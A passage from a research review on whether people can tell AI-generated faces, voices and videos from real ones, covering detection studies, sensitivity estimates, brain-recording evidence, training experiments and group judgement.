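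Viewers could tell fully generated clips from real ones to some extent, although the paper is subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore" and describes 52.6% as near chance. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, so d′ was about 0.8. If they called real clips fake at the same rate in the other two collections, where accuracy on real videos was similar, d′ there was between 1.2 and 1.4. Fully generated clips were considerably harder to detect than the fakes in those collections.

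Tests of more varied scenes give similar results. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Each person judged nine real clips and nine from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney that the researchers had screened for realism. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with almost no bias towards calling clips real or generated.

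These viewers had a realistic idea of their own accuracy. Before starting, they expected to get 62% right on average, and their average certainty about individual clips was 64%. But they overestimated how well they would do compared with other people, ranking themselves about 13 percentile points too high on average. Overconfident viewers were also more likely to judge clips human-made and to say they would share them.

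Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that detection varied widely between kinds of generated video. Their 87 viewers, who also watched without sound, caught 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from text. Each method used a different model, so the gap may reflect the quality of the models more than whether the video started from an image or from text. Viewers also called 36% of real clips fake, including about half of the nature footage, so unusual real scenery can look synthetic.

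In the largest test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 16,038 generated and 1,812 real videos, with three people assigned to each. They were right 60.3% of the time on generated videos and 71.9% of the time on real ones. They could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so they called real videos fake at most 28.1% of the time.

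Runway, which makes video generators, tested its own Gen-4.5 on 1,043 people. Each judged ten real and ten generated five-second clips, and the company did not hand-pick the generated ones. Runway reports that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" the generated clips from real video. Drew reports an overall accuracy of 57.1% in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds*.

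The 90% figure is weak evidence of how convincing the clips were, because 20 clips are too few to show that a person has a weak ability to spot fakes. Suppose "reliably" meant getting at least 15 right, which someone guessing would do only about 2% of the time. If every participant had a true accuracy of 57.1%, only about 8% of them would reach 15.

| Study | Generated videos | Fakes caught | Real videos called fake | Approximate d′ |
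|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, from text | 43% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | – | – | 0.7 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven recent models | 53% | 24% | 0.8 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Nine generation sources | 60% | Up to 28% | At least 0.8 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | LTX Video, from an image | 79% | 36% | 1.2 |

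(The value for Runway assumes that viewers favoured neither answer.) Most of these values are between 0.2 and 0.8, as are the results for the strongest image generators in the legal evidence study and for commercial voices in the 2026 listening game. Movement alone no longer seems to give viewers a clear advantage, though several tests used clips of only five seconds. The political speeches averaged 21 seconds, which gave viewers more time to notice a fault.

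Sound might restore some of the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI outputs combining video, sound and text appear easier to detect than text or sound alone. This fits the results for political speeches. Veo 3 and Sora 2 can generate a soundtrack together with the picture, but the studies by Xue, Sarfraz, Shykula and their colleagues all left the sound out. Klein and colleagues included soundtracks, and their observers still did worst with sound alone. The gain from adding sound may be smaller than it was for the speeches, because a model that generates voice and mouth movements together is more likely to match them than two separate programs are.

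## Does any difference come from the senses or from the fakes?

People did slightly better on audio than on images in the older surveys, but much better on faces than on voices in the newest experiment. Human hearing and sight didn't change between those studies, so at least part of the difference must come from the fakes or from the way researchers tested people.

The audio advantage in older studies has four possible explanations. Hearing and sight may work differently. Image generators may have become convincing before voice generators. The test items may have differed in length, selection or subject. Or people may have been more inclined to answer "real" for one medium than for the other.

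### Seeing a face as a whole

People recognise a face mostly from the arrangement of its features rather than by checking each one, which psychologists call holistic perception. This is why an upside-down face is hard to recognise, even though every feature is still there. Cooke and colleagues suggested that holistic perception also explains their participants' low scores on faces.

In two experiments, turning fake faces upside down did not make them much easier to catch, although it should have if holistic perception hides local flaws. *Are you for real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) showed faces for a fifth of a second to 200 people, half of whom saw them inverted, and inversion made little difference. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (Becker, Conduit and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with deepfake videos in which people caught fewer fakes when the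 faces were inverted, misaligned or partly hidden.

The two results may differ because a face swap puts a synthetic inner face on a real head, and the mismatch is easiest to see when viewing the face as a whole. A fully generated face has no such mismatch. Neither result supports the idea that holistic perception makes fakes harder to detect, though a fifth of a second is too short to search a face for small flaws, whether it is upright or inverted.

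### Faces close to the average

A second explanation is that generated faces look real because they are typical. Psychologists describe faces as points in a "face space", whose dimensions are the ways faces vary. Typical faces cluster near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. A generator learns what thousands of photographs have in common, so its faces tend to fall near the centre. Typical faces seem familiar, and viewers may take that familiarity as a sign of a real face. This would produce the hyperrealism effect that Miller and colleagues found.

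Moshel and colleagues generated faces at two settings of a control that limits how much each face can differ from the generator's average face. At the loose setting, people could tell the generated faces from photographs, with a d′ of 0.48. At the tight setting, d′ was −0.17, because people called 63% of the generated faces fake but 69% of the photographs. The loose setting also produces more visible errors, so this comparison can't show whether the difference came from how typical the faces were or how well they were made.

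Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*. They asked 25 students to rate 220 photographs and 220 faces generated by StyleGAN2, without mentioning AI. On a five-point scale, the students rated the generated faces as more familiar (2.70 against 2.24) and more attractive (3.12 against 2.31). Another 25 students were asked which faces were artificial. They identified only 33% of the generated faces and mistook 38% of the photographs for generated ones.

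A memory experiment is evidence against the idea that AI-generated faces look real because they are typical. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found that people remembered AI-generated faces better than real ones. Typical faces are normally harder to remember than distinctive ones, so if generated faces were more typical, people should have remembered them less well.

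Hyperrealism depends on the generator. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people recognised only about 20% of new faces made with ChatGPT as fake and accepted about 62% of real photographs as real, a d′ of roughly −0.5. Yet participants in Ivory and colleagues' experiment could often recognise Firefly faces as fake. Both experiments tested sight, so face space can explain at most why some fakes succeed.

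### Hearing a voice over time

Listeners can't keep examining speech the way viewers can keep examining a photograph, so they have to compare what they have just heard with what they know about the language's rhythm, stress and intonation. This fits the finding by Cooke and colleagues that people judged audio somewhat better in languages they spoke.

A flaw in rhythm can be measurable without being noticeable. The loudness of speech rises and falls about four times a second, roughly once per syllable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, compared Mandarin sentences read by three people with clones of the same speakers made with the open-source tool GPT-SoVITS. Both had the four-a-second pattern, but the clones had weaker fluctuations at faster rates, between about 5 and 12 a second. For the better clones, the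 difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Before training, thirty native speakers judging whether each sentence came from a person or an AI had a d′ of just 0.38.

Listeners also process familiar and unfamiliar voices differently. They recognise a familiar voice by matching it to a remembered pattern that includes pitch, breathiness and, according to *The Benefit of Bimodal Training in Voice Learning*, the speaker's own way of pronouncing sounds. They have no such pattern for a stranger's voice, so they can only compare one recording with another. A person's voice varies a good deal from day to day, which is why listeners in the study by Tang and Groh often failed to match two genuine recordings of the same speaker.

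Knowing the speaker should therefore help most with identity judgements, but it may not help when the fake reproduces the features people use to recognise someone. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, viewers accepted 31.9% of manipulated videos of very well-known people as genuine, compared with 26.7% of manipulated videos overall.

Lavan and colleagues describe a proposal, similar to face space, that a voice sounds more natural the closer it is to a prototype of the human voice. In their experiments, generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular, were much less convincing than clones, although the proposal might suggest they would sound the most natural. Companies use generic voices for advertisements and audiobooks, so perhaps they sound like a typical narrator instead of a typical person. Zhou and colleagues' clones fit the proposal better, since they lost their sources' accents and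 sounded more "humanlike". Lavan and colleagues leave open whether voices lack a hyperrealism effect because the technology is not good enough or because people perceive voices and faces differently.

### What brain activity shows

Brain recordings can show whether a sense picks up differences that people don't report. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp and gives precise timing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and shows which regions are active.

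Moshel and colleagues recorded EEG from 22 students who viewed rapid streams of pictures while watching for a colour change in a central dot. Nobody told the students until afterwards that some of the pictures were fake. The researchers then trained software to tell from the EEG whether a student was seeing a photograph or a generated face, and tested it on faces left out of the training.

For the more realistic faces, the software's accuracy rose above chance about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, peaked at 52.1% at 200 milliseconds and returned to chance soon after 240. Single moments of EEG are very noisy, so the low peak is evidence of a difference but doesn't measure its size. The difference vanished when the faces were upside down, which suggests that it depended on seeing the face as a whole. But turning the faces upside down hardly affected people's judgements. There was also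 no evidence that the faces the software classified best were the ones people judged best, although there was such a link for the less realistic faces. People apparently weren't using this signal to judge whether the more realistic faces were real.

Newer studies also found differences in brain activity for faces that people couldn't reliably identify. Proverbio and Dosaikina analysed EEG from 26 people whose only task was to spot faces with a bluish tint. An early response, at about 190 milliseconds, was slightly larger for photographs, while most responses between 250 and 450 milliseconds were larger for generated faces. In a 2026 conference poster, *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception*, Dixon, DiCostanzo and colleagues used fMRI to compare responses to photographs and StyleGAN3 faces. Participants performed at chance when telling them apart, but their early visual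 regions responded more strongly to the photographs.

These differences may not mean that the brain detects artificial origin. The generated faces and the photographs showed different people, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. Although Proverbio and Dosaikina matched their two sets for symmetry, expression, hair and background, the generated faces were more attractive and familiar, and the researchers interpret the later EEG responses as signs of those qualities. Real faces that people find equally attractive might produce the same responses.

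For video, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* reports no significant difference in viewers' EEG or eye movements between real and face-swapped clips, which were shown without sound. The paper concludes that there is no hidden signal for a protective device to read. But viewers were right about 80% of the time, so their brains must have distinguished many of the clips in ways the equipment missed. The headset had ten channels, compared with 64 electrodes in the study by Moshel and colleagues, and its software reduced the signals to broad states such as engagement and distraction. The equipment did register a difference for look-alikes, real people who resemble a celebrity. Seeing the wrong person may change a viewer's attention more than seeing a badly blended face.

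Yang and colleagues at first found no difference in how closely listeners' EEG followed the loudness of human and cloned voices. After listeners had heard 12 minutes of labelled examples, differences appeared about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds after changes in the sound, but listeners did not get significantly better at telling the voices apart (measured by d′). Yang and colleagues conclude that the auditory system adapts before people can use what it has learned. However, they tested the sessions before and after training separately, and finding a significant difference in only one is weaker evidence of change than comparing the two directly. Their other EEG analyses found little.

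In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) taught 25 people the voices of four men, then scanned them with fMRI while they judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same man. Accuracy was 87% when both recordings were natural and 69% when the second was a clone. When participants compared the words instead of the speakers, they scored about 90% with natural voices and 89% with clones, so the clones were easy to understand.

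The auditory cortex, which processes sound, responded more to clones than to real voices in the identity task, and the researchers found no clear sign that this depended on the task. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was less active when people judged the identity of clones than in the other conditions. Participants could also hear a difference, rating the clones, which came from a voice-conversion tool entered in a 2018 competition, as less natural than the real voices. The less natural a participant found the clones, the larger the difference in their auditory cortex response.

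Brain activity can differ between real and fake even when people report no difference. So far, researchers have found this more readily for faces than for voices, possibly because of how they designed the tests. Yang and colleagues used clones of the same three speakers saying the same sentences, which removes many incidental differences between real and fake. A comparable face study would compare photographs with generated pictures of the same people.

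### Blind listeners, hearing loss and age

If sharper hearing made fakes easier to catch, blind people might have an advantage. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) cite evidence that blind people are better at distinguishing pitches and locating sounds, but generally no better at recognising voices. But *The Right Temporal Lobe and the Enhancement of Voice Recognition* reports better voice recognition in people blind from birth or infancy. *The Impact of Spectral and Temporal Degradation on Vocoded Speech Recognition* found that 25 people who became blind early in life understood speech in noise better than 25 sighted people.

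Blind people don't seem to be better than sighted people at detecting fake audio. In *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*, Han, Mitra and Billah (2024) found that the two groups had comparable accuracy, although each had its own strengths. Both listened for accent, inflection, breathing and emotion. If the blind listeners heard finer differences in pitch, they may not have known which ones mattered.

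Hearing loss has a clearer effect. Pasternak and colleagues found that when only the voice in a video was fake, deaf viewers caught less than half as many fakes as hearing viewers. Hard-of-hearing viewers caught 90.0%, almost exactly the same share as hearing viewers, and users of cochlear implants caught 79.4%. Implants can distort pitch and intonation, which may explain their users' lower score.

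The equal scores of hearing and hard-of-hearing viewers are weak evidence that the two groups detect fakes equally well. The 90.0% is 27 correct answers out of 30. The three groups with hearing loss also called 29.7% of real clips fake on average, compared with 11.2% for hearing viewers. If the 29.7% rate held for hard-of-hearing viewers, their d′ was about 1.8, against 2.5 for hearing viewers.

Age affects the detection of fake audio more than fake images, at least in the earlier surveys. In 2026, Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their analysis covered players aged 18 to 49, which excludes the ages when hearing loss is most common. Poor hearing can remove an advantage that audible flaws would otherwise give, but it can't explain why audio had an advantage.

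### Did image generators mature first?

The best evidence that the quality of the fakes matters comes from the survey by Frank and colleagues. Audio's lead over images was by far the largest in Germany, where the recordings sounded more robotic, even though participants in all three countries used the same senses to answer almost identical questions.

The generator also affects hit rates much more than the medium does. Hit rates differed by about 25 percentage points between groups of voice systems in the 2026 listening game, and by more than 40 between image generators in the legal evidence study. The gap between audio and images in the news-feed study was about four points.

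The dates fit the idea that AI-generated images became convincing before AI-generated audio, at least for faces. StyleGAN2, released in 2020, produced faces that people couldn't tell from photographs or even judged more real. Players in the Müller and colleagues game, which used voice systems from 2019, had a d′ of about 1.2. With ElevenLabs clones a few years later, d′ was between 0.1 and 0.7. On this evidence, fake voices became as convincing as fake faces about four years later. But American listeners in the survey by Frank and colleagues were already close to guessing in 2022, with a speech system that was not especially new, so the gap may have been shorter.

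The face scores since then don't simply reflect whether image or voice generators improved faster. StyleGAN2's face model generated only faces, while Firefly generates pictures of almost anything. A general-purpose generator can be newer and more capable overall but worse at faces, which would explain why fake faces went from slightly harder to detect than fake voices to much easier.

Newer voice systems aren't always more convincing either. Müller and Choong's players caught 76.8% of fakes from flow-matching systems, a recent design that gradually turns noise into speech, compared with 75.4% of fakes from the older family that includes Tacotron 2.

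Detection has become harder in both media. Müller and Choong report that players caught 74.9% of fakes from older designs and 65.4% of those from commercial services and systems that work like chatbots. After accounting for how often these players called real speech fake, d′ was about 1.0 for the older designs and 0.8 for the newer ones. Das found a larger fall for images, but the two comparisons cover different periods and different kinds of people, so they can't show whether detection is getting harder faster for audio or for images.

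An early lead for image generators is therefore a good explanation of why people detected fake audio more reliably in older studies, but there is little sign that audio generators still lag. For the strongest image generators and for commercial voices, d′ is now mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. If voices were still following faces, listeners would next judge clones to be human more often than real speakers. Lavan and colleagues did not find that with ElevenLabs clones in 2024.

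### Unequal items and unequal bias

Selection could explain audio's older advantage without any difference in the quality of the generators, since Frank and colleagues used pre-screened faces but unscreened speech. Even a small part of the effect that Kamali and colleagues found for hand-picked images would cancel audio's lead of two to four points.

Lavan and colleagues modelled their screening of voices on the face studies, and their results for voice clones were much closer to those for StyleGAN2 faces than most other voice studies' results were. The similar screening may explain this, but they also cleaned up the real recordings, which could be another reason.

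Subject matter could also explain the difference. In the news-feed study, scores differed about twice as much between faces and landscapes as between images and audio.

Length is harder to equalise, because a second of listening and a second of looking provide different amounts of evidence. Ivory and colleagues showed each face for 2.75 seconds. In that time, a viewer can look at about eight points and return to any of them, while a listener hears about eleven syllables, each only once.

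Truth bias explains less. In the survey by Frank and colleagues, people in all three countries were more inclined to accept images than audio. American participants caught 5.5 percentage points more of the fake audio than of the fake images, but their overall accuracy was only two points higher, and bias accounts for most of the difference between those figures. With bias removed, audio still had a small lead (a d′ of about 0.04 against −0.09). Ivory and colleagues also found a stronger truth bias for faces than for voices, yet their participants did better on faces, so truth bias can't explain why the two studies got opposite results.

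### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would start by filming several hundred volunteers answering questions. Each recording would provide a still image, a voice clip, a silent video and a video with sound of the same person. The researchers would then make fakes of these people using several generators for each medium, all released within a few months of one another. They would select the fakes the same way in every medium, either by always using the first result or by having independent judges choose the best of, say, ten attempts.

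Each observer would judge all the media, but never the same volunteer twice. Half the items would be real. One group of observers would see or hear each item once for a fixed time, and a second group could look and replay as they liked. Observers would rate their suspicion on a scale, so the researchers could calculate d′ and AUC and check whether suspicion varied equally for real and fake items. A separate group who knew the volunteers would make the identity judgements.

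Such an experiment would need many more items than researchers have used so far. If accuracy again has a standard deviation of 15 points from item to item, measuring a gap between two media to within two points would take about 430 items in each medium. Using the same volunteers in every medium might reduce that number, and no volunteer would have to judge every item.

Several existing studies meet some of these conditions:

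| Study | What the researchers kept equal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory and colleagues | Observers, average exposure time, share of fakes | The same people in both media, several generators, equal selection |
| Groh and colleagues | Speakers and words in sound, silent video and video with sound | Still images, speakers who aren't famous |
| Cooke and colleagues | The same videos with and without sound | Matching images and audio clips, current generators |
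| Frank and colleagues | Wording of the survey, share of fakes | The same observers, equal selection |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Observers, type of video | Sound without a picture, still images |

Ivory and colleagues come closest for faces and voices, and Groh and colleagues for sound and video.

Even in a fair experiment, the results would depend on both people's senses and the quality of the fakes. If people caught more fake voices than fake faces, the voices might contain more flaws. Separating the two explanations requires an independent measure of how much evidence the fakes contain, and detection software could provide a rough one. In the 2026 listening game, a detector was right 94.5% of the time and people 68.7%. For an unbiased judge, these scores correspond to sensitivities (d′) of about 3.2 and 1.0, so people were about 30% as sensitive as the detector. With the StyleGAN2 faces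 that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used, the better algorithm was right 97% of the time, while people were no better than chance.

On those figures, listeners used some of the available evidence and viewers used almost none. This comparison is the best hint that hearing itself might have an advantage, but it sets many voice systems against a single face generator and relies on two unrelated detectors. With Firefly faces and ElevenLabs clones, the result could easily be the opposite.

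## Can people be trained to detect fakes by ear or by eye?

Training can make people much better at recognising generated faces, at least when the training and test faces come from the same generator. The few experiments on voices have had much weaker results. In some, listeners became more suspicious or less hesitant, but hardly more accurate.

### An hour of rating faces

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tested 45 people at the Australian National University before and after about an hour of practice. All of them improved. In one test, participants had to pick out a face generated with StyleGAN3 shown with two photographs. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80% (Dawel, Mah and colleagues, *People can learn to spot AI faces*), and several people came close to 100%. None of the test faces had appeared in the training.

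Participants practised by rating faces on six qualities: symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. According to Yildirim, they completed six blocks of 96 ratings and learned each time whether the face was real or generated. Generated faces tend to score higher on the first three qualities and lower on the others, but participants weren't told this and had to discover it from the examples.

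Participants scored 40% on the three-face test before training, only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, and 80% afterwards. Under the model used for the earlier calculations, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 1.65, which would take an unbiased person from about 55% to 80% on single faces. A Canadian laboratory repeated the experiment with equally strong results. Its director says in MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent", which is too small for a rise from 40% to 80% but would fit a gain of nearly 30 percentage points on single faces.

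Dawel and colleagues conclude from a control study, in which people took the test twice, that repeating the test can't explain the gain. This control doesn't show whether the ratings mattered, because the trained participants completed nearly 600 labelled trials and might have learned as much from the labels alone. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same labelled faces and asking them to rate something irrelevant, such as the background colour. Dawel and colleagues only "speculate" that attention to overall impressions made the difference.

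The three-face test also can't measure false alarms, because one face in every set is generated. Someone who has learned that generated faces are symmetrical and attractive might start to doubt photographs of symmetrical, attractive people.

Dawel and colleagues don't yet know how long the benefit of training lasts or whether it carries over to other generators. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team is working on a shorter version of the training with lasting benefits.

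Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training people to detect generated faces can last for weeks. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. Trainees received instructions on which features to look at and practiced on examples. Untrained people did worse than chance because they judged generated faces to be more real than photographs. Trained people did better than chance, and still did 20 days later in the two experiments that included a delayed test.

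### Five minutes of looking for flaws

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) also used StyleGAN3, but they taught people to look for artefacts. Participants saw six generated faces with the faults pointed out, such as badly drawn hair or a single tooth in the middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the six examples again. The training took about five minutes.

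Separate groups took the test with and without the training. Typical participants caught 31% of the fakes without it (d′ = −0.49) and 51% with it (d′ = −0.07), so the training only brought them up to chance. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports that trained participants called 49% of real faces fake, about the same share as untrained ones, so the training didn't simply make them more inclined to call any face fake.

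The gain was 0.4, compared with about 1.4 in the Australian experiment. The Australian training took about twelve times as long and included far more labelled examples, so its larger gain doesn't prove that overall impressions are better cues than flaws. Typical participants who had learned to look for flaws took 3.0 seconds over each face instead of 1.6, while those who had practised rating faces became faster.

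Training people to spot flaws in fakes has had mixed results elsewhere. Gray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which accuracy was around 60% with three versions of this training and 51% without training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Training on voices

Yang and colleagues tested listeners before and after playing them nine stories of about 90 seconds each, labelled as human or AI. The second test used new sentences. Listeners' d′ for telling human speech from clones rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the change was not statistically significant, and the true gain could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.3.

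The listeners' bias changed more clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners became more inclined to answer "AI" because two thirds of the training recordings were AI-generated. But the direction of this shift is uncertain. The paper reports that listeners became less inclined both to call human speech human and to call AI speech AI, which is impossible when there are only two answers.

Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, taught students to listen for five cues that language experts had chosen: odd pitch, misplaced pauses, missing or exaggerated bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t", audible breathing, and poor sound quality. The students took the same test a month before and a month after a lesson of 15 to 20 minutes. The 99 trained students improved by one percentage point, while the 32 students in the control group,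 who had only read an article about deepfakes, improved by four points.

The lesson did make students slightly less likely to answer "unsure". When trained students heard clips they had been unsure about again, they recognised 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real recordings, apparently because they settled most of their doubts by answering "fake". The lesson also presented breathing as a possible sign of real speech, a cue that often misled listeners in the study by Warren and colleagues.

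The control group was small, and a month may have been long enough for students to forget what they had learned. The clips also came from collections of older fakes. Still, the result gives little reason to teach people a list of audible cues. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that such training can help, but only modestly.

With feedback, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points in the 2021 listening game but by only four in the 2026 one. Müller and Choong found that accuracy in the 2026 game stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The 2021 game used 13 voice systems, compared with 138 in 2026, so its players heard the same systems repeatedly and could learn their flaws. Some of the improvement in either game may also come from weaker players leaving early. In 2026, only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing by round 50.

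The table compares the gains. The values for the games assume that players favoured neither answer.

| Study | Training | d′ without training | d′ with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawel and colleagues | Faces: about an hour of labelled ratings | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| Gray and colleagues, typical viewers | Faces: five minutes on flaws | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Müller and colleagues | Voices: about ten rounds of feedback, 13 systems | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
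| Müller and Choong | Voices: more than 15 rounds of feedback, 138 systems | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| Yang and colleagues | Voices: 12 minutes of labelled stories | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

Five minutes of training on faces improved detection more than 12 minutes of training on voices, but the viewers got feedback on their own answers, while the listeners only heard recordings. The viewers also scored below chance before training, which suggests they noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. Correcting that mistake may be easier than teaching people to hear a difference they hadn't noticed.

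There is much less evidence on training people to detect fake audio. Yang and colleagues tested only 30 people. The Australian experiment gave people an hour of labelled practice with faces from a single generator, but none of these voice experiments gave listeners equivalent practice. The 2021 game suggests that such practice might work for voices.

Reviews of the literature don't settle whether detection is easier to teach for audio or for images. The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues gives an average accuracy of 65.1% (interval 55.2% to 74.5%) for experiments that tried to help people detect fakes, compared with 55.5% across all experiments. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the overall average, so the benefit could be very small. The 65.1% also includes methods that aren't training, such as advice from detection software and videos with exaggerated artefacts. Somoray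 and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found mixed results for attempts to improve detection. They note that the studies are hard to compare because they measured performance in different ways.

### Confidence, expertise and natural talent

Before training, confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In earlier work by Dawel and colleagues, the most confident people made the most errors on generated faces. They may be judging by older fakes they remember. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that many people still rely on outdated visual cues. After the Australian training, participants' confidence matched their accuracy better.

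In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people's confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy for faces but not for voices. They link this to the way people in everyday life recognise faces more accurately than voices and are less easily distracted while doing so. Listeners therefore have little reason to trust their own certainty that a voice is real.

In the 2026 listening game, players who gave themselves the top rating for IT skill had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Familiarity with deepfakes made no significant difference in the news-feed study by Cooke and colleagues.

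Exceptional face recognition is a better predictor, but its effect is limited. Gray and colleagues recruited super-recognisers, who had scored far above average on at least three face recognition tests. Without training, they caught 41% of the fakes and had a d′ of 0.02, which was better than typical participants but no better than chance. Five minutes of training brought typical participants to about the same level as untrained super-recognisers. Trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes, with a d′ of 0.74.

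Super-recognisers gained at least as much from learning about flaws as other people did. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers' advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws, since people who already relied on flaws should have had less to learn. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study suggesting that super-recognisers may notice, without realising it, that generated faces are unusually close to the average. Their advantage may not extend to video. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which super-recognisers were no better than others at detecting deepfake videos.

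Researchers know much less about talented listeners. Lavan and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that musicians, phoneticians and audio engineers might hear differences that others miss, and that a voice clone might not convince someone who knows the speaker well.

### Do groups do better than individuals?

Averaging several people's judgements partly cancels out random errors, such as those made when one listener mishears a pause and another is distracted. But it won't correct an error that everyone shares, such as believing that a computer can't imitate breathing.

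Signal detection theory can show how much a group gains. Suppose every member has the same d′, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging the suspicion of n people gives:

d′(group) = d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent (their correlation, ρ, is 0), nine people together are three times as sensitive as one. If ρ is 0.5, nine people are only 1.3 times as sensitive, and a group of any size is at most 1.4 times as sensitive. Mai and colleagues got a large improvement by averaging listeners' ratings. That would require ρ to be no more than about 0.14, so most of the errors must have been specific to individual listeners rather than shared.

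Voting can even make a shared error worse. If each viewer has a 60% chance of judging a certain real photograph to be fake, the majority of 101 viewers will be wrong about 98% of the time. The same would happen with generated faces that most people find more real than photographs. This may be why the studies that Gray and colleagues cite have conflicting results on whether pooling judgments helps with generated faces.

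Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members discuss whether pictures, videos and recordings are AI-generated. Some people already know the answer and post items to challenge the others. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the community's opinion and asks the poster for the correct answer.

The community's verdict was right on 72.3% of the 285 challenges for which Elmas had both a verdict and the correct answer. It identified 80% of the AI-generated items but called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Individual members who explained their reasoning were right 66% of the time. Elmas states that they would have scored 69% by always answering "real", but only 63% of the posts in that comparison were real, and the other published figures imply that about half of the comments were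 about AI-generated items. On those figures, individuals had a d′ of about 0.9, so they could detect AI-generated media to some extent, contrary to what the paper's title implies.

An increase from 0.9 to 1.3 is roughly what the formula predicts for a large group with a ρ of 0.5. Members can read each other's comments before they answer, so one person's mistake can spread. They also share a tendency to suspect AI, which grew during the year. The odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month, but the community also seemed to get better at catching AI-generated items, so its overall accuracy changed little.

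In a discussion, one member who finds the original source can settle the question for everyone, which averaging can't do. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited an outside source, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries. The kind of post may explain some of this difference, because the summaries came mostly from posts by people who wanted help, while the rules for challenges forbade members from revealing the answer.

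The Reddit community was right about 72% of photographs and 75% of videos, but only two of the challenges were audio recordings, which is too few to tell whether groups are better with sound or pictures.

### Do the cues expire?

The main objection to training is that it teaches people to spot today's fakes, which may not help with later ones. In *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026), Macdonald writes that a software update or a different prompt can remove the clues people have learned, and Dawel points out that fraudsters can also avoid pictures with obvious flaws. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of experiments that recorded where people looked, found that fakes were harder to detect when they had fewer visible anomalies. Consistent with this, Das found that accuracy fell for newer image generators.

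Dawel and colleagues reply that overall impressions may remain useful for longer than particular flaws. A generator that no longer makes mistakes with hands or earrings may still produce typical faces. The prediction is plausible, but they have tested it on only one generator, and they acknowledge that the clues may differ for other models.

People who make fakes can also weaken this cue. The setting that Moshel and colleagues varied lets a generator produce less typical faces, though with more visible errors. Someone using a prompt-based generator could ask for a crooked nose or choose the most distinctive face from several attempts. The cue may be inconsistent even without such efforts. Sulimani and colleagues found that people remembered generated faces better than real ones, whereas the Australian training relies on generated faces being less memorable.

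Knowing that generated faces are too average would probably be least useful for detecting deepfakes of real people. A face swap copies a person's features, including unusual ones, so the result can be as distinctive as that person.

Voice clones may have a similar weakness that listeners could learn to recognise. The clones that Zhou and colleagues tested lost some of their speakers' accents and sounded more alike than the speakers did. Listeners could train much as the Australian participants did with faces, by rating voices for accent, fluency and distinctiveness while learning which were cloned. That training would help less as cloning tools got better at preserving accents.

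## What do these limits mean for fraud by phone and by video call?

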